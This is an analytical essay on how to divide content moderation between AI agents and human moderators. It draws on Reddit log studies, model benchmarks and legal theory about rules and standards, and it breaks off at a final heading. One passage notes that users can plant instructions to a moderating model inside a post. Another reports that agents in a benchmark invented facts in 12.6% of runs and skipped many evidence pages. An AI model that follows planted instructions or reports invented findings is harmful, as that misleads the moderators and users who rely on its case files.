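# Dividing content moderation decisions between AI agents and human moderators

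## How a moderation decision is made, and what AI can do in it

Content moderation is the work of deciding whether the things people post online break the rules of a platform or community, and what to do about those that do. It covers threats, pornography and spam, but also many matters specific to one community, like homework questions on a science forum. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), hundreds of billions of pieces of content were produced on Facebook and Instagram in three months, and the company removed less than 1% of them. No workforce could read all of that, so software has long done part of the job. In July 2026 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, traced the history of this automation from spam filters and keyword lists to the AI that Facebook announced in 2017, and then to the pandemic of 2020. Platforms suddenly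 had fewer human moderators during the pandemic, so they expanded their automation, and it remained in place afterwards.

How to divide moderation work between software and people is still an open question. Under one proposal, AI agents would collect the background to a case, and people would judge the cases that the rules do not settle. Whether this is a good idea depends on what happens to a post between the first complaint and the last appeal.

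### One comment, from report to appeal

Reddit is made up of thousands of discussion boards, called subreddits, each with its own volunteer moderators. Another user, a filter that the moderators set up, or Reddit's own spam detection can flag a comment. The comment then goes into the moderation queue, a list of flagged items waiting for a person to review them.

In *Think about it like you're a firefighter*, Bajpai and Chandrasekharan (2025) surveyed 110 Reddit moderators about how they use this queue. Over 84% said they at least sometimes leave it mid-review to look for context. They read the surrounding conversation, the user's past posts, or the log of earlier moderation actions, and some ask a colleague. One moderator of a book community uses a search engine to check whether a book cover is real.

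Once the moderator has the facts, they judge the comment against a rule and pick an action. On Reddit, they can approve the comment, remove it, lock the whole thread or ban the user. Other platforms have other options, such as leaving a post up behind a warning label. On Patreon, where fans pay creators for their work, staff may hide or remove a single item and notify its owner, who can then edit it, delete it or appeal (Patreon, 2026).

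The stages can run out of order or more than once. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a comment that a bot removed because it contained a listed word. A moderator restored the comment, but a second moderator removed it again, and it stayed removed. A case is disputed when moderators, or a moderator and a bot, take opposite actions like this.

This whole process can be very fast. For the United States in the second half of 2025, Snap, the company behind Snapchat, reported a median time from detection to final action of eight minutes for self-harm and suicide and one minute for harassment, which leaves little time to read a user's history.

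### Paid reviewers and volunteers

On Facebook and TikTok, the company writes one policy for the whole world, and paid reviewers, many of them contractors, apply it alongside the company's software. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) counted 26,298 words in Meta's policy, most of them detailed instructions for enforcement, and 10,643 in TikTok's. This detail is meant to help reviewers in different countries reach the same result. In 2019, MIT Technology Review described the job as contract work at minimum wage with few benefits, and by July 2026 RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) expected many of the people who had helped train the AI to lose their jobs to it. Outsiders have limited knowledge of this side of moderation because platforms have often refused to explain their automation or have made misleading statements about it, according to Tech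 Policy Press' *An Advocate's Guide to Automated Content Moderation*.

Volunteers work under rules that they or their predecessors wrote. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025) collected 67,545 unique rules from 5,225 subreddits. Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, is similar. Some servers ban nudity and others allow it. *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2024) found an average of seven rules per server at about fifteen words each, so a typical rulebook is about a hundred words long. Because the written rules are so short, moderators rely a lot on what they know about the community.

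This affects what AI can take over. A paid reviewer applies someone else's rule, and a company might reasonably hope to write that rule well enough for a machine to apply. A volunteer who removes a comment is often also working out what the rule should be. In *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026) worry that communities which hand enforcement to AI will lose this expertise and start to word their rules for the model instead of for their members. They offer no measurements to support this, but the mechanism is plausible.

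### Four kinds of automation

**Pattern-matching rules** are the oldest kind still in wide use. Somebody writes a pattern, and the system takes a fixed action whenever the text of a post matches it. Discord, a chat service, gives the example of "free Nitro", a bogus offer of its paid subscription, for which one pattern can replace a list of 50 spellings. Reddit's version is AutoModerator. According to its own description, quoted in *Automation in Moderation* (Bloch-Wehba, 2021), it is limited to tasks needing "little or no human judgement", and human moderators can override it at any time.

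Reddit moderators rely heavily on Automoderator, according to *Human-Machine Collaboration for Content Regulation* (Jhaver, Birman and colleagues, 2019), which draws on interviews with 16 moderators and on the researchers' own experience moderating subreddits for over a year. Alipour and colleagues studied logs of 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 subreddits and found that bots took 44.1% of the actions. Those subreddits had chosen to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so the share elsewhere could be quite different.

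Patterns are limited because they only match characters. For example, the subreddit r/AskHistorians forbids speculative answers. AutoModerator can look for the words "what if", but people can speculate without using them.

**Classifiers** give a post a score or a label for a fixed category, such as hate speech. Engineers train them on thousands of examples labelled by hand. The platform then picks a threshold score, above which the system acts alone or below which it refers the post to a person. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) notes the familiar problems that labelling is slow and that the models miss sarcasm and coded language. Success figures can also make classifiers seem more effective than they are. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that, of the ISIS and Al Qaeda content Facebook removed, AI had flagged 99 percent before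 any person saw it. That figure leaves out the content that neither AI nor people caught.

According to Neumann and colleagues, classifiers now screen content first on almost all the major platforms, and people mostly review edge cases and appeals or label training data. Bluesky, a smaller network, splits the work by category. Software labels content such as pornography, nudity and self-harm, while human moderators apply the labels "rude", "intolerance" and "threat".

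**Language models given a written policy** need no training examples. The model reads the policy and the post, then returns a decision, with a stated reason if the prompt asks for one. A moderator can change a rule by editing its wording. Reddit's new Rules Hub, which Android Authority (2026) reports was tested in over 700 communities, uses language models this way to compare a post with the intent of a rule.

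Early results were poor. *Watch Your Language* (Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric, 2023) tested GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, on 95 subreddits. The model was given each subreddit's rules and 1,000 of its comments, half of which moderators had removed. In the median subreddit, it agreed with the moderators 64% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Its precision was 83%, so moderators had removed most of the comments it flagged, but its recall was 40%, so it missed 60% of the comments they had removed. On r/askscience, it did worse than chance. Median recall also fell from 63% to 40% between two versions of the model released about three months apart, on identical prompts and comments.

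*LLM-Mod* (2024) reports a similar pattern for GPT-3.5 on 744 posts. The model passed 92.3% of the acceptable posts and caught 43.1% of the violations. It could spot a "what if" question, but on r/changemyview, where people must defend a view they actually hold, it could not tell that the author of a post was describing a friend's opinion.

Those models are long obsolete. Majumdar and colleagues tested 2026 models on 4,000 real Bluesky posts, including pictures, that they had labelled themselves under Bluesky's policy. On 1,000 posts drawn at random, Google's Gemini 3.5 had a recall of 67% and a precision of 55%. Bluesky's own combination of classifiers and people flagged nothing wrongly in that sample, but its recall was 12%. Gemini's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.60, and Bluesky's was 0.22.

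Only about 27 of those 1,000 posts broke the rules, so each recall figure is based on few posts, and the researchers used their own reading of the policy to judge violations. The comparison with 2023 is also rough, because half of the older test set consisted of removed comments. Still, current models find many violations that a working moderation system misses. Their results also depend on how much of the policy they are given. With only short definitions of the labels, they flagged far too many posts, and adding detailed rules roughly halved the number flagged.

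Security and cost limit this approach. Neumann and colleagues point out that a user can plant instructions to the model inside a post, and that the platform's prompt ranks below those of the model's developer. Running Gemini 3.5 over the 4,000 posts cost between $26 and $49, or about a cent a post. At that price, a hundred billion posts would cost about a billion dollars. So platforms tend to use small, fast models for the easy posts, which are the majority, as Kath and colleagues describe, and large models for the rest.

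**Agents** are language models that can take several steps and use tools. An agent receives a case and the means to investigate it, such as a search of the user's past posts, and produces findings and perhaps a recommendation or an action. People use the word loosely. La Cava and Tagarelli call their six models agents, but they discarded all user data and showed the models only a post and a server's rules, so these models belong with the language models above.

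Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?*, built tasks that do require looking things up, including 150 in Reddit moderation. For instance, a post might look harmless until the agent opens several users' histories and finds that they are raiding the community together. The best of eight models scored 77 out of 100 on its Reddit decisions, with partial credit for cautious alternatives, but opened only 62% of the pages that held the evidence. Across the whole benchmark, which also includes shopping and Wikipedia tasks, 12.6% of runs contained invented facts. The models tested, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are older than today's. If an agent is to gather evidence for a person to judge, the share of evidence pages it opens matters more than its decision score.

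### Five tasks under one name

Moderation includes several jobs, and these tools do some better than others. Finding content that breaks the rules has been automated the longest, but that automation is still far from complete. Majumdar and colleagues examined 1,000 posts that Bluesky had not labelled but that closely resembled ones it had, and judged that 35% broke the rules.

Moderators leave the queue to gather facts, and agents are meant to do this work for them. It involves a policy choice that is easy to miss, which is what facts to consider. One moderator in Bajpai and Chandrasekharan's survey checks whether whoever wrote a borderline comment has a record of trolling anywhere on Reddit. Another refuses to "punish a person for behavior outside of the sub". An agent that fetches a user's whole history is already applying the first moderator's policy.

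Interpreting the rule is a separate task, since two people, or two models, can apply the same policy to the same post and reach different conclusions. Google's Gemma 4 often labelled posts "rude" that Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 labelled safe. When Majumdar and colleagues asked for supporting passages, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it.

Somebody then has to choose the sanction. The same insult may lead to a warning if it is a one-off, a suspension if it is a habit, and a permanent ban if it is part of a trolling campaign. The choice depends more on the person's record than on the wording of the post, so a system that reads only the post cannot make it properly.

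The last task is answering for the decision, which means explaining it to the user, hearing any objection and taking the blame if it was wrong. Neumann and colleagues argue that a language model cannot take responsibility and should therefore only assist or supplement human decisions. The premise seems right, but it doesn't support such a strong conclusion, because a company can answer for its spam filter without anyone reading each message. The premise does imply that some person or institution has to be responsible for every decision, however accurate the software gets.

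### Agents gather, people judge

Under the proposed division, software finds the content and an agent collects the facts into a case file, with a source for each item. If the rule plainly settles the matter, the system can act. In a grey-zone case, where moderators who know the rules could still reasonably disagree, a person interprets the rule, chooses the sanction and is accountable for both. The division is appealing because moderators already spend their time looking for context, which a machine could gather before they review the case.

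The plan only works if someone can say which cases are grey. The comment that two moderators fought over may have been grey, or perhaps only one of them had read the thread. The system must also recognise a grey case before any person has looked at it. A middling classifier score indicates doubt about the category, which is different from predicting that moderators would disagree, and an agent that never opened the decisive page may have no reason to flag the case. Finally, there is little point in sending these cases to people unless they judge them better than the AI would. The log of the twice-removed comment does not help much here. The second moderator's decision stood because nobody acted after it, and the log does not show whether it was right.

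## How often moderators disagree, and how AI performs on disputed cases

Alipour and colleagues counted such conflicts in 4.3 million log entries, which include the case of the twice-removed comment. The entries cover the five years up to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and record approvals and removals by 783 people and 67 bots. The researchers sorted the cases into four groups, based on whether the decision was disputed and whether a bot was involved.

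At most 7.8% of the comments in the moderation logs, or about one in thirteen, were disputed. The paper's headline figure of one in seven is too high because it is based on the share of log entries that come from disputed cases (13.54%, or 578,251 entries). Every disputed case has at least two entries, so there are at most about 289,000 disputed cases among the 3.7 million comments.

### Most disputes are corrections of a filter

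The paper gives two figures for the role of bots that seem to contradict each other. It reports that 46% of disputed cases include at least one bot. But its comparison of who acted first and who acted last shows that 87% of disputes start with a bot and end with a person. Another 5% start or end with a bot in some other order, so at least 92% of disputes must involve a bot.

The 46% makes sense only as the bots' share of log entries in disputed cases. When a bot removes a comment and a person restores it, the log gains one entry from each, so bots should account for roughly half. Assuming two entries per case, the paper's own breakdown gives 48%. The 46% can't be a share of cases, because the counts behind it add up to 578,251, the number of log entries. It also can't be the share of entries that belong to cases with a bot, because disputes between people, which are under 8% of the total,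 would then have to contain the other 54% of entries, or at least 27 entries per comment. The 46% and the 87% can therefore both be correct, but only the 87% describes cases.

In 93% of those bot-to-person disputes, the bot removed the comment and a person approved it in the next step. These cases make up about 81% of all disputes. One user opened a comment about body fat with "fellow europoor here", and AutoModerator removed it because "europoor" was on a list of racist terms. Another filter, for a banned topic, caught the word "entrenched" because it contains "tren". Both are mistakes by a crude filter, and two human moderators would probably not disagree about either.

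Some of the disputes may not be mistakes. According to one bot notice in the data, a subreddit was filtering all comments by default for fear that Reddit's staff would intervene. Whenever a moderator releases such a comment, the log records a dispute, even though nobody disagreed.

Only 7.8% of disputes both start and end with a person. That is at most about 22,500 comments, or 0.6% of the total. Conflicts between people are somewhat more common than this, because some disputes that a bot started also involve people disagreeing with each other, as with the twice-removed comment.

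### Which rules people dispute

Moderators and bots can record a reason for an action, but only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments had a usable one. Almost 40% of comments were in the log because a moderator had put the whole thread under review, and the researchers excluded those. They sorted the rest by type of rule.

Trolling made up almost 10% of the disputed cases and 5% of the undisputed ones. Hate speech (9% of disputed cases), brigading (8%) and harassment (7%) were also more common among disputes. Brigading is when users of one subreddit act together to disrupt another. Suicide accounted for 1.5% of disputes and almost no undisputed cases. Format rules, such as a minimum comment length, made up almost 11% of undisputed cases, and people rarely disputed removals for spam or bare links either.

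This is roughly what one would expect, since anyone can check a character limit, while identifying trolling depends on what the user was trying to do. But the categories mix hard judgments with bad filters. For example, "europoor" counts as a hate speech case. Undisputed decisions can also be wrong. AutoModerator removed a comment whose author said they were scrolling "like an idiot", and the moderators of political subreddits rarely reverse removals of this kind.

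Alipour and colleagues also examined 11,587 cases in which one moderator reversed another's decision. The moderator who reversed it had on average 51 days more experience (95% confidence interval 37 to 65). They interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. The gap is small, though, in a group whose members joined as early as 2012. Part of it may also result from how the researchers measured experience, because they counted it up to the date of each action and the reversal always comes second. A longer-serving moderator may also have the final say because of their standing in the team, whether or not they are right.

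### When two moderators judge the same comment

Logs show a disagreement only if a second moderator acts. Finding the rest requires asking two moderators about the same comment. Koshy, Bajpai and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring User-Moderator Alignment on r/ChangeMyView*, using 134 old comments and four of the subreddit's 19 moderators. The two moderators asked about a comment disagreed with each other 14% of the time. They disagreed with the team's original decision 26% of the time.

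*Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) identifies only one other direct test, in which moderators of another large discussion subreddit disagreed on 23% of 222 comments. These rates aren't comparable with the 0.6% from the logs, partly because the r/changemyview sample consisted mostly of comments that users had reported or moderators had removed. Still, the rates suggest that many grey-zone cases receive only one decision and so never appear disputed. Disputed cases are therefore a poor measure of the grey zone, because they include many filter errors and leave out disagreements that nobody had a chance to record.

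### How hard the disputed comments are

To test whether disputed comments are harder to judge, Alipour and colleagues used a measure called pointwise V-information, or PVI. It captures how much the text of a comment helps a given type of model to predict the decision. They trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on part of the cases, and then had it estimate the probability of each outcome for the others. For a comment with text $x$ and final decision $y$, it comes to

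$$\mathrm{PVI}(x, y) = \log_2 \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y)}$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability the model assigns to the actual decision given the comment, and $q(y)$ is how common that decision is overall. In a sample with equal numbers of approvals and removals, $q(y)$ is 0.5. If the model assigns the actual decision a probability of 90%, PVI is 0.85. At 50%, PVI is zero because the text did not help the model predict the decision. At 10%, PVI is −2.3 because the text led the model to favor the opposite decision.

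Low PVI doesn't track disagreement very well. Disputes between people had lower PVI than undisputed decisions by people across almost the whole range, which on its own would support the paper's conclusion that disputed cases are "inherently harder". But undisputed cases with a bot also had low PVI, and disputes involving a bot had higher PVI than the undisputed human decisions.

More likely, the decision often depends on something outside the comment's text. For example, bots remove some comments because the account is too new, which no model could learn from the comment alone. One removed comment ends "after the smoke cleared, it was a good experiment". Its PVI was −2.9, meaning the model gave removal a probability of about 7%. A person who saw only those words would probably have made the same prediction.

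### How the language models did

The researchers then gave six language models a sample of 24,000 cases, 1,000 from each subreddit. Half the cases were disputed, and half of both the disputed and undisputed cases had ended in removal. Each case included the comment and the subreddit's name, description and rules. The table shows the models' macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for approvals and for removals.

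| Model | Undisputed, people only | Undisputed, with a bot | Disputed, people only | Disputed, with a bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

A coin flip scores 0.50 on a balanced sample, so Llama 70B's 0.51 on disputes between people is no better than guessing. The scores well below 0.50 probably come from models that lean towards one answer, since approving everything would score 0.33. (The sample is balanced for disputed cases as a whole and not for each of the two groups, but an uneven group would only lower the coin's score slightly.)

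The scores on undisputed cases are also poor. For comparison, *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2025) reports macro-F1 scores of 0.74 to 0.89 for specialised moderation models on a collection of ten research datasets, where every text has a single label, "safe" or "unsafe". The best of those models had trained on the same collection, which inflates its score. Even so, matching a particular community's decisions seems much harder than recognising generally offensive text, whether or not the case is disputed.

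### Missing context or real disagreement?

Alipour and colleagues' results can't support their conclusion that automating contested cases is "fundamentally limited", or the claim in the published version's abstract that work on improving the models is "unpromising".

One problem is that the paper treats the last action as correct, which makes the first moderator in every two-person dispute wrong. The paper has no human score for comparison, and moderators who were new to these cases and saw only the comment might also have scored near 0.50. A second analysis, which compares Llama 70B's answers with the individual actions of human moderators in disputed cases, has the same flaw. It finds a baseline match of about 53%, but if one moderator approved a comment and another removed it, any answer will match exactly one of them, so a figure near 50% is partly guaranteed.

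The models also had no access to the thread or the user's history, which moderators leave the queue to find. A low score could mean that the case was a matter of judgment, or that the model lacked a fact that would have settled it. The communities were mostly political, and much better models now exist. The bots in the logs also predate the era of language models. Android Authority reports that moderators can now let Reddit's Rules Hub remove suspected violations automatically. Such a tool should make fewer "europoor" mistakes, which would change the typical dispute.

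*PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests how much context helps a model apply subreddit rules. It pairs comments under which a Reddit moderator publicly cited a rule with comments from the same discussions that drew no action. The model must pick the broken rule from the subreddit's full list or answer that no rule was broken, which is correct half the time. GPT-5.2 scored 55.0% with only the comment and the subreddit's description and rules, and 57.7% when it also had the thread, the original post and labels showing who wrote what. So the missing conversation explains little of the difficulty, at least for this model. User history could still matter, but the benchmark leaves it out for privacy reasons.

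The scoring is strict because a model that correctly flags a comment is still marked wrong if it names the wrong rule. In one example from r/santamonica, a user told another that they "must work for Dell" and called Dell a "right wing a-hole". GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respecting other users, which counted as an error because the correct answer was the rule against calling people paid shills.

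GPT-5.2 did best on civility rules, at 69%, and worse than the 50% baseline on relevance (44%) and low effort (43%). In the logs, harassment was one of the categories that moderators disputed most. The two datasets are quite different, but these results are a reason not to assume that the cases people argue about are the ones a model gets wrong.

Past decisions seem to help models more than the thread does. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) ran the same benchmark on two models that return a choice and a probability instead of written text. Giving one model, Jev, five similar past decisions from the same subreddit raised its accuracy from 48.4% to 53.6%. In six large communities with many more decisions to draw on, its accuracy rose from 52.7% to 65.1%. Some of what looks like hard judgment is therefore local knowledge that the written rules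 leave out. The other model, Laya, gained 1.4 points on the benchmark and lost 1.4 in the large communities, so the benefit depends on the model.

There is also some evidence that moderators disagree even when they have enough context. In the r/changemyview study, moderators saw each comment, the one it replied to and the original post, and could say what else they needed. Koshy and colleagues report that the moderators rarely needed anything else but still disagreed on 14% of the comments. The study covers a single community whose rules are mostly about how people argue, so history may matter less there than in a case of brigading.

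None of these tests used cases that were known to be contested. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, came closer by using 1,000 comments that several people had rated for hate speech. They gave five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano different priorities, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and compared the copies' decisions and stated reasons. The pattern of disagreement among the copies correlated at 0.41 with disagreement among the human raters. The method can therefore pick out some contested comments in advance, but Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that it can't identify why people disagree about them. A single model's confidence may be a worse guide. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model can be more confident where people disagree more, so a system that relies on its confidence could treat satire or a reclaimed slur as an easy case.

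A better experiment would take cases that human moderators disagreed on and give a current model the thread, the user's history and similar past decisions. Moderators who had never seen the cases would judge them from the same material. If the moderators mostly agreed with each other and the model agreed with them, the earlier failures were due to missing context. If the moderators split evenly, no model could score well on an answer key that depends on who acted last.

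## Why some decisions resist written rules

When moderators keep disagreeing about the same kind of comment, the team can try to write a better rule. Codification means turning the grounds of a decision into written rules that someone else can apply with the same result. If a team could codify everything it decides, its grey zone would disappear and software could do most of its work. Legal theorists have spent decades explaining why courts never codify everything they decide. Most of their reasons also apply to moderation, but those reasons support human judgment less than one might expect.

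### Rules that run out

The best-known explanation comes from the British legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule banning vehicles from a park clearly covers cars and buses, but it may or may not cover bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this open texture. Any general word has plain cases that everyone agrees on and borderline cases that the wording doesn't settle.

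Hart traces the problem to two handicaps: rule-makers can't foresee every combination of facts, and so they haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Whoever banned vehicles from the park preferred quiet to cars, but never had to choose between quiet and children with toy cars. Somebody has to make that choice when the first toy car appears. Guidelines for interpreting the rule reduce the uncertainty but can't eliminate it, because they also use general words.

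A science forum's ban on homework questions has the same weakness. Suppose a retired engineer working through an old textbook for fun asks for help with an exercise. The moderators wanted to stop students from getting strangers to do their assignments, and did not consider this kind of case. They could define homework as any textbook exercise, but in Hart's view such a definition settles future cases "in the dark", before anyone knows what they will be.

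Some rules avoid this problem because one feature matters so much that the circumstances rarely change the answer, as in Hart's example of killing. Others work because people mainly need a clear convention, like which side of the road to drive on. A minimum comment length is also a convention, which may be why moderators rarely dispute removals under format rules.

### Rules that give the wrong answer

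A rule can also be clear and still produce a bad result. In his 1958 debate with Hart, Lon Fuller imagined a railway station that bans sleeping to stop people from living there. The ban also covers a passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, thinks this is a better example than Fuller's more famous one, a military truck that a group wants to mount in the park as a war memorial. People can argue about whether a truck on a pedestal is still a vehicle, but the passenger is clearly asleep. Moderators face the same problem when a forum bans slurs and a user quotes the abuse they have received to ask for help.

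These misfires are hard to avoid because a rule is a generalisation that stands in for a purpose, and the two rarely match exactly (Schauer, 1991, *Rules and the Rule of Law*). A "no dogs allowed" rule keeps a well-behaved guide dog out of a restaurant but doesn't cover bears or pigs. Word filters can also cover too much, as the one that caught "entrenched" did, or too little, as one for "what if" does.

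When a rule's wording conflicts with its purpose, whoever applies the rule can follow either one. Schauer treats this choice largely as a question of who holds power, because following the purpose moves the decision from the people who wrote the rule to the people who apply it. Meta's long policy keeps most decisions at head office, while a Mastodon server's short rulebook leaves most of them to whoever is moderating that day.

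Schauer also tentatively suggests that narrowing a rule to spare someone is a smaller use of power than stretching it to catch someone. If so, restoring the post that quotes a slur should need less authority than removing a post that no rule covers.

### When a rule isn't worth writing

Legal theorists distinguish rules, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, from standards, such as an instruction to drive safely. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) bases the distinction on timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while what a standard requires is decided afterwards, by someone judging what they did.

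Rules usually cost more to write. Standards usually cost more to use, because people have to work out what they mean each time. The better choice therefore depends on how often the question comes up. Let $F_r$ and $F_s$ be the costs of writing the rule and the standard, and $c_r$ and $c_s$ the costs of applying each to one case. The rule is cheaper overall once the number of cases $n$ is large enough:

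$$n > \frac{F_r - F_s}{c_s - c_r}$$

Suppose the moderators of a television forum need 20 hours longer to agree on a detailed spoiler rule than on "be considerate about spoilers", and the detailed rule saves two minutes per case. They recover the extra time after 600 cases. A large forum might handle that many in a month and a small one might never do so, so the small one can reasonably keep the vague rule. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a rule if they can easily work out in advance what it requires.

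### Knowledge that people can't put into words

Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, argues that people know things they cannot put into words, such as how they keep their balance on a bicycle. Recognition also depends on such knowledge. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but that knowledge is useless until they have learnt to apply it at the bedside. An experienced moderator may likewise spot a troll from a series of comments that are each polite, without being able to explain how.

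Polanyi describes an experiment in which psychologists briefly showed people nonsense syllables and followed some of them with an electric shock. The subjects soon anticipated the shock when they saw those syllables, but when asked which syllables they were, they named the wrong ones. If moderators are similar, a rule based on their own account of how they spot trolls could fail even though their judgments are good.

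This knowledge can still be passed on. Polanyi's medical students acquire it by practising under a teacher. It is harder to write down than to teach, which matters for AI because models can also learn from examples.

### Three diagnoses for a hard case

These theories suggest sorting hard cases by what makes them hard. A case may lack a fact, which an agent might find, or a clear rule, which someone could write. In other cases, people may agree on the facts and the rule but weigh the values differently, so someone with authority has to choose.

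A team could test whether moderators disagree because they lack a fact, lack a rule or hold different values. If they agree once they have seen everything an agent can find about the case, they lacked a fact. If they still disagree, they could try to write a rule for such cases and have colleagues apply it to new ones. If the colleagues reach the same decisions, the team lacked a rule. If the moderators can't agree on what the rule should be, they probably differ over values, and more research won't help. Two moderators may also disagree because of tacit knowledge, when only one of them recognises a familiar pattern, so they should talk before anyone draws a conclusion.

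Sarcasm is hard to judge mostly because facts are missing. Kath and colleagues cite research on the sentence "Sorry, I cannot do it for you", which people can take as neutral or abusive depending on the speaker's tone. A written comment has no tone of voice, but the thread or the author's past posts may show what the author meant. Someone who has argued against a ban for years probably doesn't mean "great idea, ban them all" literally. When the context doesn't help, moderators need a rule for doubtful cases, such as going by how an ordinary reader would take the comment.

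When an insult is newly invented, moderators are also missing a fact at first, namely what the word means to the people using it. Recent posts will usually show that. Once moderators know the meaning, the insult is an ordinary case of open texture. The community has already decided against insults, so extending the rule to a new one rarely makes anyone rethink their values.

Reclaimed slurs are hard to write rules for. If a user calls himself and his friends by a slur for gay men, it matters whether he is gay and whether his friends mind. An agent could try to infer his sexuality from his post history, but a community may well find that search more objectionable than the slur. Even if the agent knew these facts, some members may want the word banned no matter who uses it, while others may think a ban would punish the people it is supposed to protect.

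An account's history often shows whether the author is joking, and a rule could require a label on satire. But moderators may still disagree about whether mocking a racist claim justifies repeating it.

When a video shows newsworthy violence, such as a fatal police shooting, an agent can check whether the footage is genuine and whether news organisations have shown it, and a rule can require a warning screen. But neither the checks nor the rule settles how to weigh the public's interest in seeing what happened against the distress of the dead person's family.

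When a valued member commits a first offence, the log may already contain every relevant fact. It is also easy to write a rule that gives everyone the same penalty, or one that lets long-serving members off with a warning. It is harder to decide whether equal treatment matters more than gratitude to someone who has helped the community for years.

Most of these cases involve more than one diagnosis, so it makes sense to look for facts first, and an agent could report which facts it thinks are missing. A value conflict also doesn't have to be settled again each time, because once someone with authority decides that long service earns a warning, similar cases are routine.

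### Policy as prompt

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes how companies used to automate a policy by turning it into guidelines for annotators, who labelled examples that engineers then used to train a classifier. Under "policy as prompt", the written policy instructs a language model directly. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt $q$ consists of an instruction, the policy and the content, and the model estimates $P(y = 1 \mid q)$, the probability that the content breaks the policy. The sample prompt also has room for the account's biography, country, follower count and recent posts, so the method can take in some context.

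The exact wording of a policy can affect an AI model's moderation decisions, even when the meaning barely changes. Palla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, sort playlist requests from a music platform into categories such as hate and self-harm. They wrote the policy in several styles while keeping its meaning nearly the same. A version with different punctuation was 78.9% accurate and a concise version 79.0%, yet the two gave different answers for some of the same requests, which a comparison of accuracy alone would have missed. With this model, the policy's punctuation could determine whether a user's request was allowed, though newer models may be more consistent.

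Policies with bullet points and sections did best in the same test. This somewhat supports the worry, which Palla and colleagues share, that people will start writing rules to suit the model.

Neumann and colleagues raise a more basic objection: moderation has never just meant applying written rules. Moderators discuss edge cases, users appeal, and words change meaning. A prompt leaves all of this out, and the model's sense of language comes from a "warped mirror of past language". The point about current usage is the easiest to answer, because an agent can look up how people are using a new word this week.

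Deliberation is harder to replace, because moderators often discover that a rule is unclear only when a case forces them to argue about it. A team can still debate its policy and edit the prompt, but if a model decides that case, the argument never happens. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) defines ambiguity collapse as a model picking one of a term's several legitimate readings, bypassing the people who would normally debate them. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to screen its library under a new law prohibiting books that depict "sex acts". The Bible is a borderline case, but a yes or no from the model hides that.

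Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one reading to be useful. They also warn that agreement between models does not solve the problem and could be worse than disagreement, because it makes a contested reading look like the only one. This is a problem for any system that uses disagreement among models to detect grey-zone cases, because models that share a bias will agree.

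### Why a model might still decide

These arguments show that people can't write everything down in advance, but not that only people can decide what is left. A language model can apply "be considerate about spoilers" without further detail, for about a cent a post. That brings $c_s$ in the inequality above much closer to $c_r$, so a detailed rule may never pay for itself. A detailed rule would still help users know in advance what the forum allows, though perhaps they could check a draft post with the same model.

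Tacit knowledge isn't an absolute barrier either. One of Mazzoni and Failla's models became more accurate when it was given similar past decisions, even though nobody had written down what those decisions had in common.

*Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) tested GPT-5 on a legal case that other researchers had given to 61 US federal judges. A woman had suffered severe injuries in a car accident, and the court had to choose between Kansas law, which caps damages for pain and suffering, and Nebraska law, which doesn't. Half the versions used a rule that applies the law of the state where the accident happened. The other half used a standard that applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. GPT-5 chose the legally correct state's law in all 200 runs, under both the rule and the standard, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

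However, the researchers who designed the case gave the standard a single right answer, so the case tests a vague phrase whose meaning is settled. Posner and Saran doubt that the law strictly requires that answer. Some of the judges' "errors" may also have been deliberate. They applied the cap in 31% of cases, although the law called for it in 46%, perhaps because they thought it unfair to limit compensation for someone so badly hurt.

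Posner and Saran's earlier study, *Judge AI* (2026), found a similar split in a war crimes appeal. When the defendant was sympathetic but precedent favoured upholding the conviction, GPT always upheld it and the human judges mostly reversed it. A model with the same tendency would probably give the valued member the standard penalty. Some moderators would find that fair and others heartless. But a community that prefers mercy could say so in the prompt, so even this case doesn't show that a person has to make each decision.

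### Who is entitled to choose

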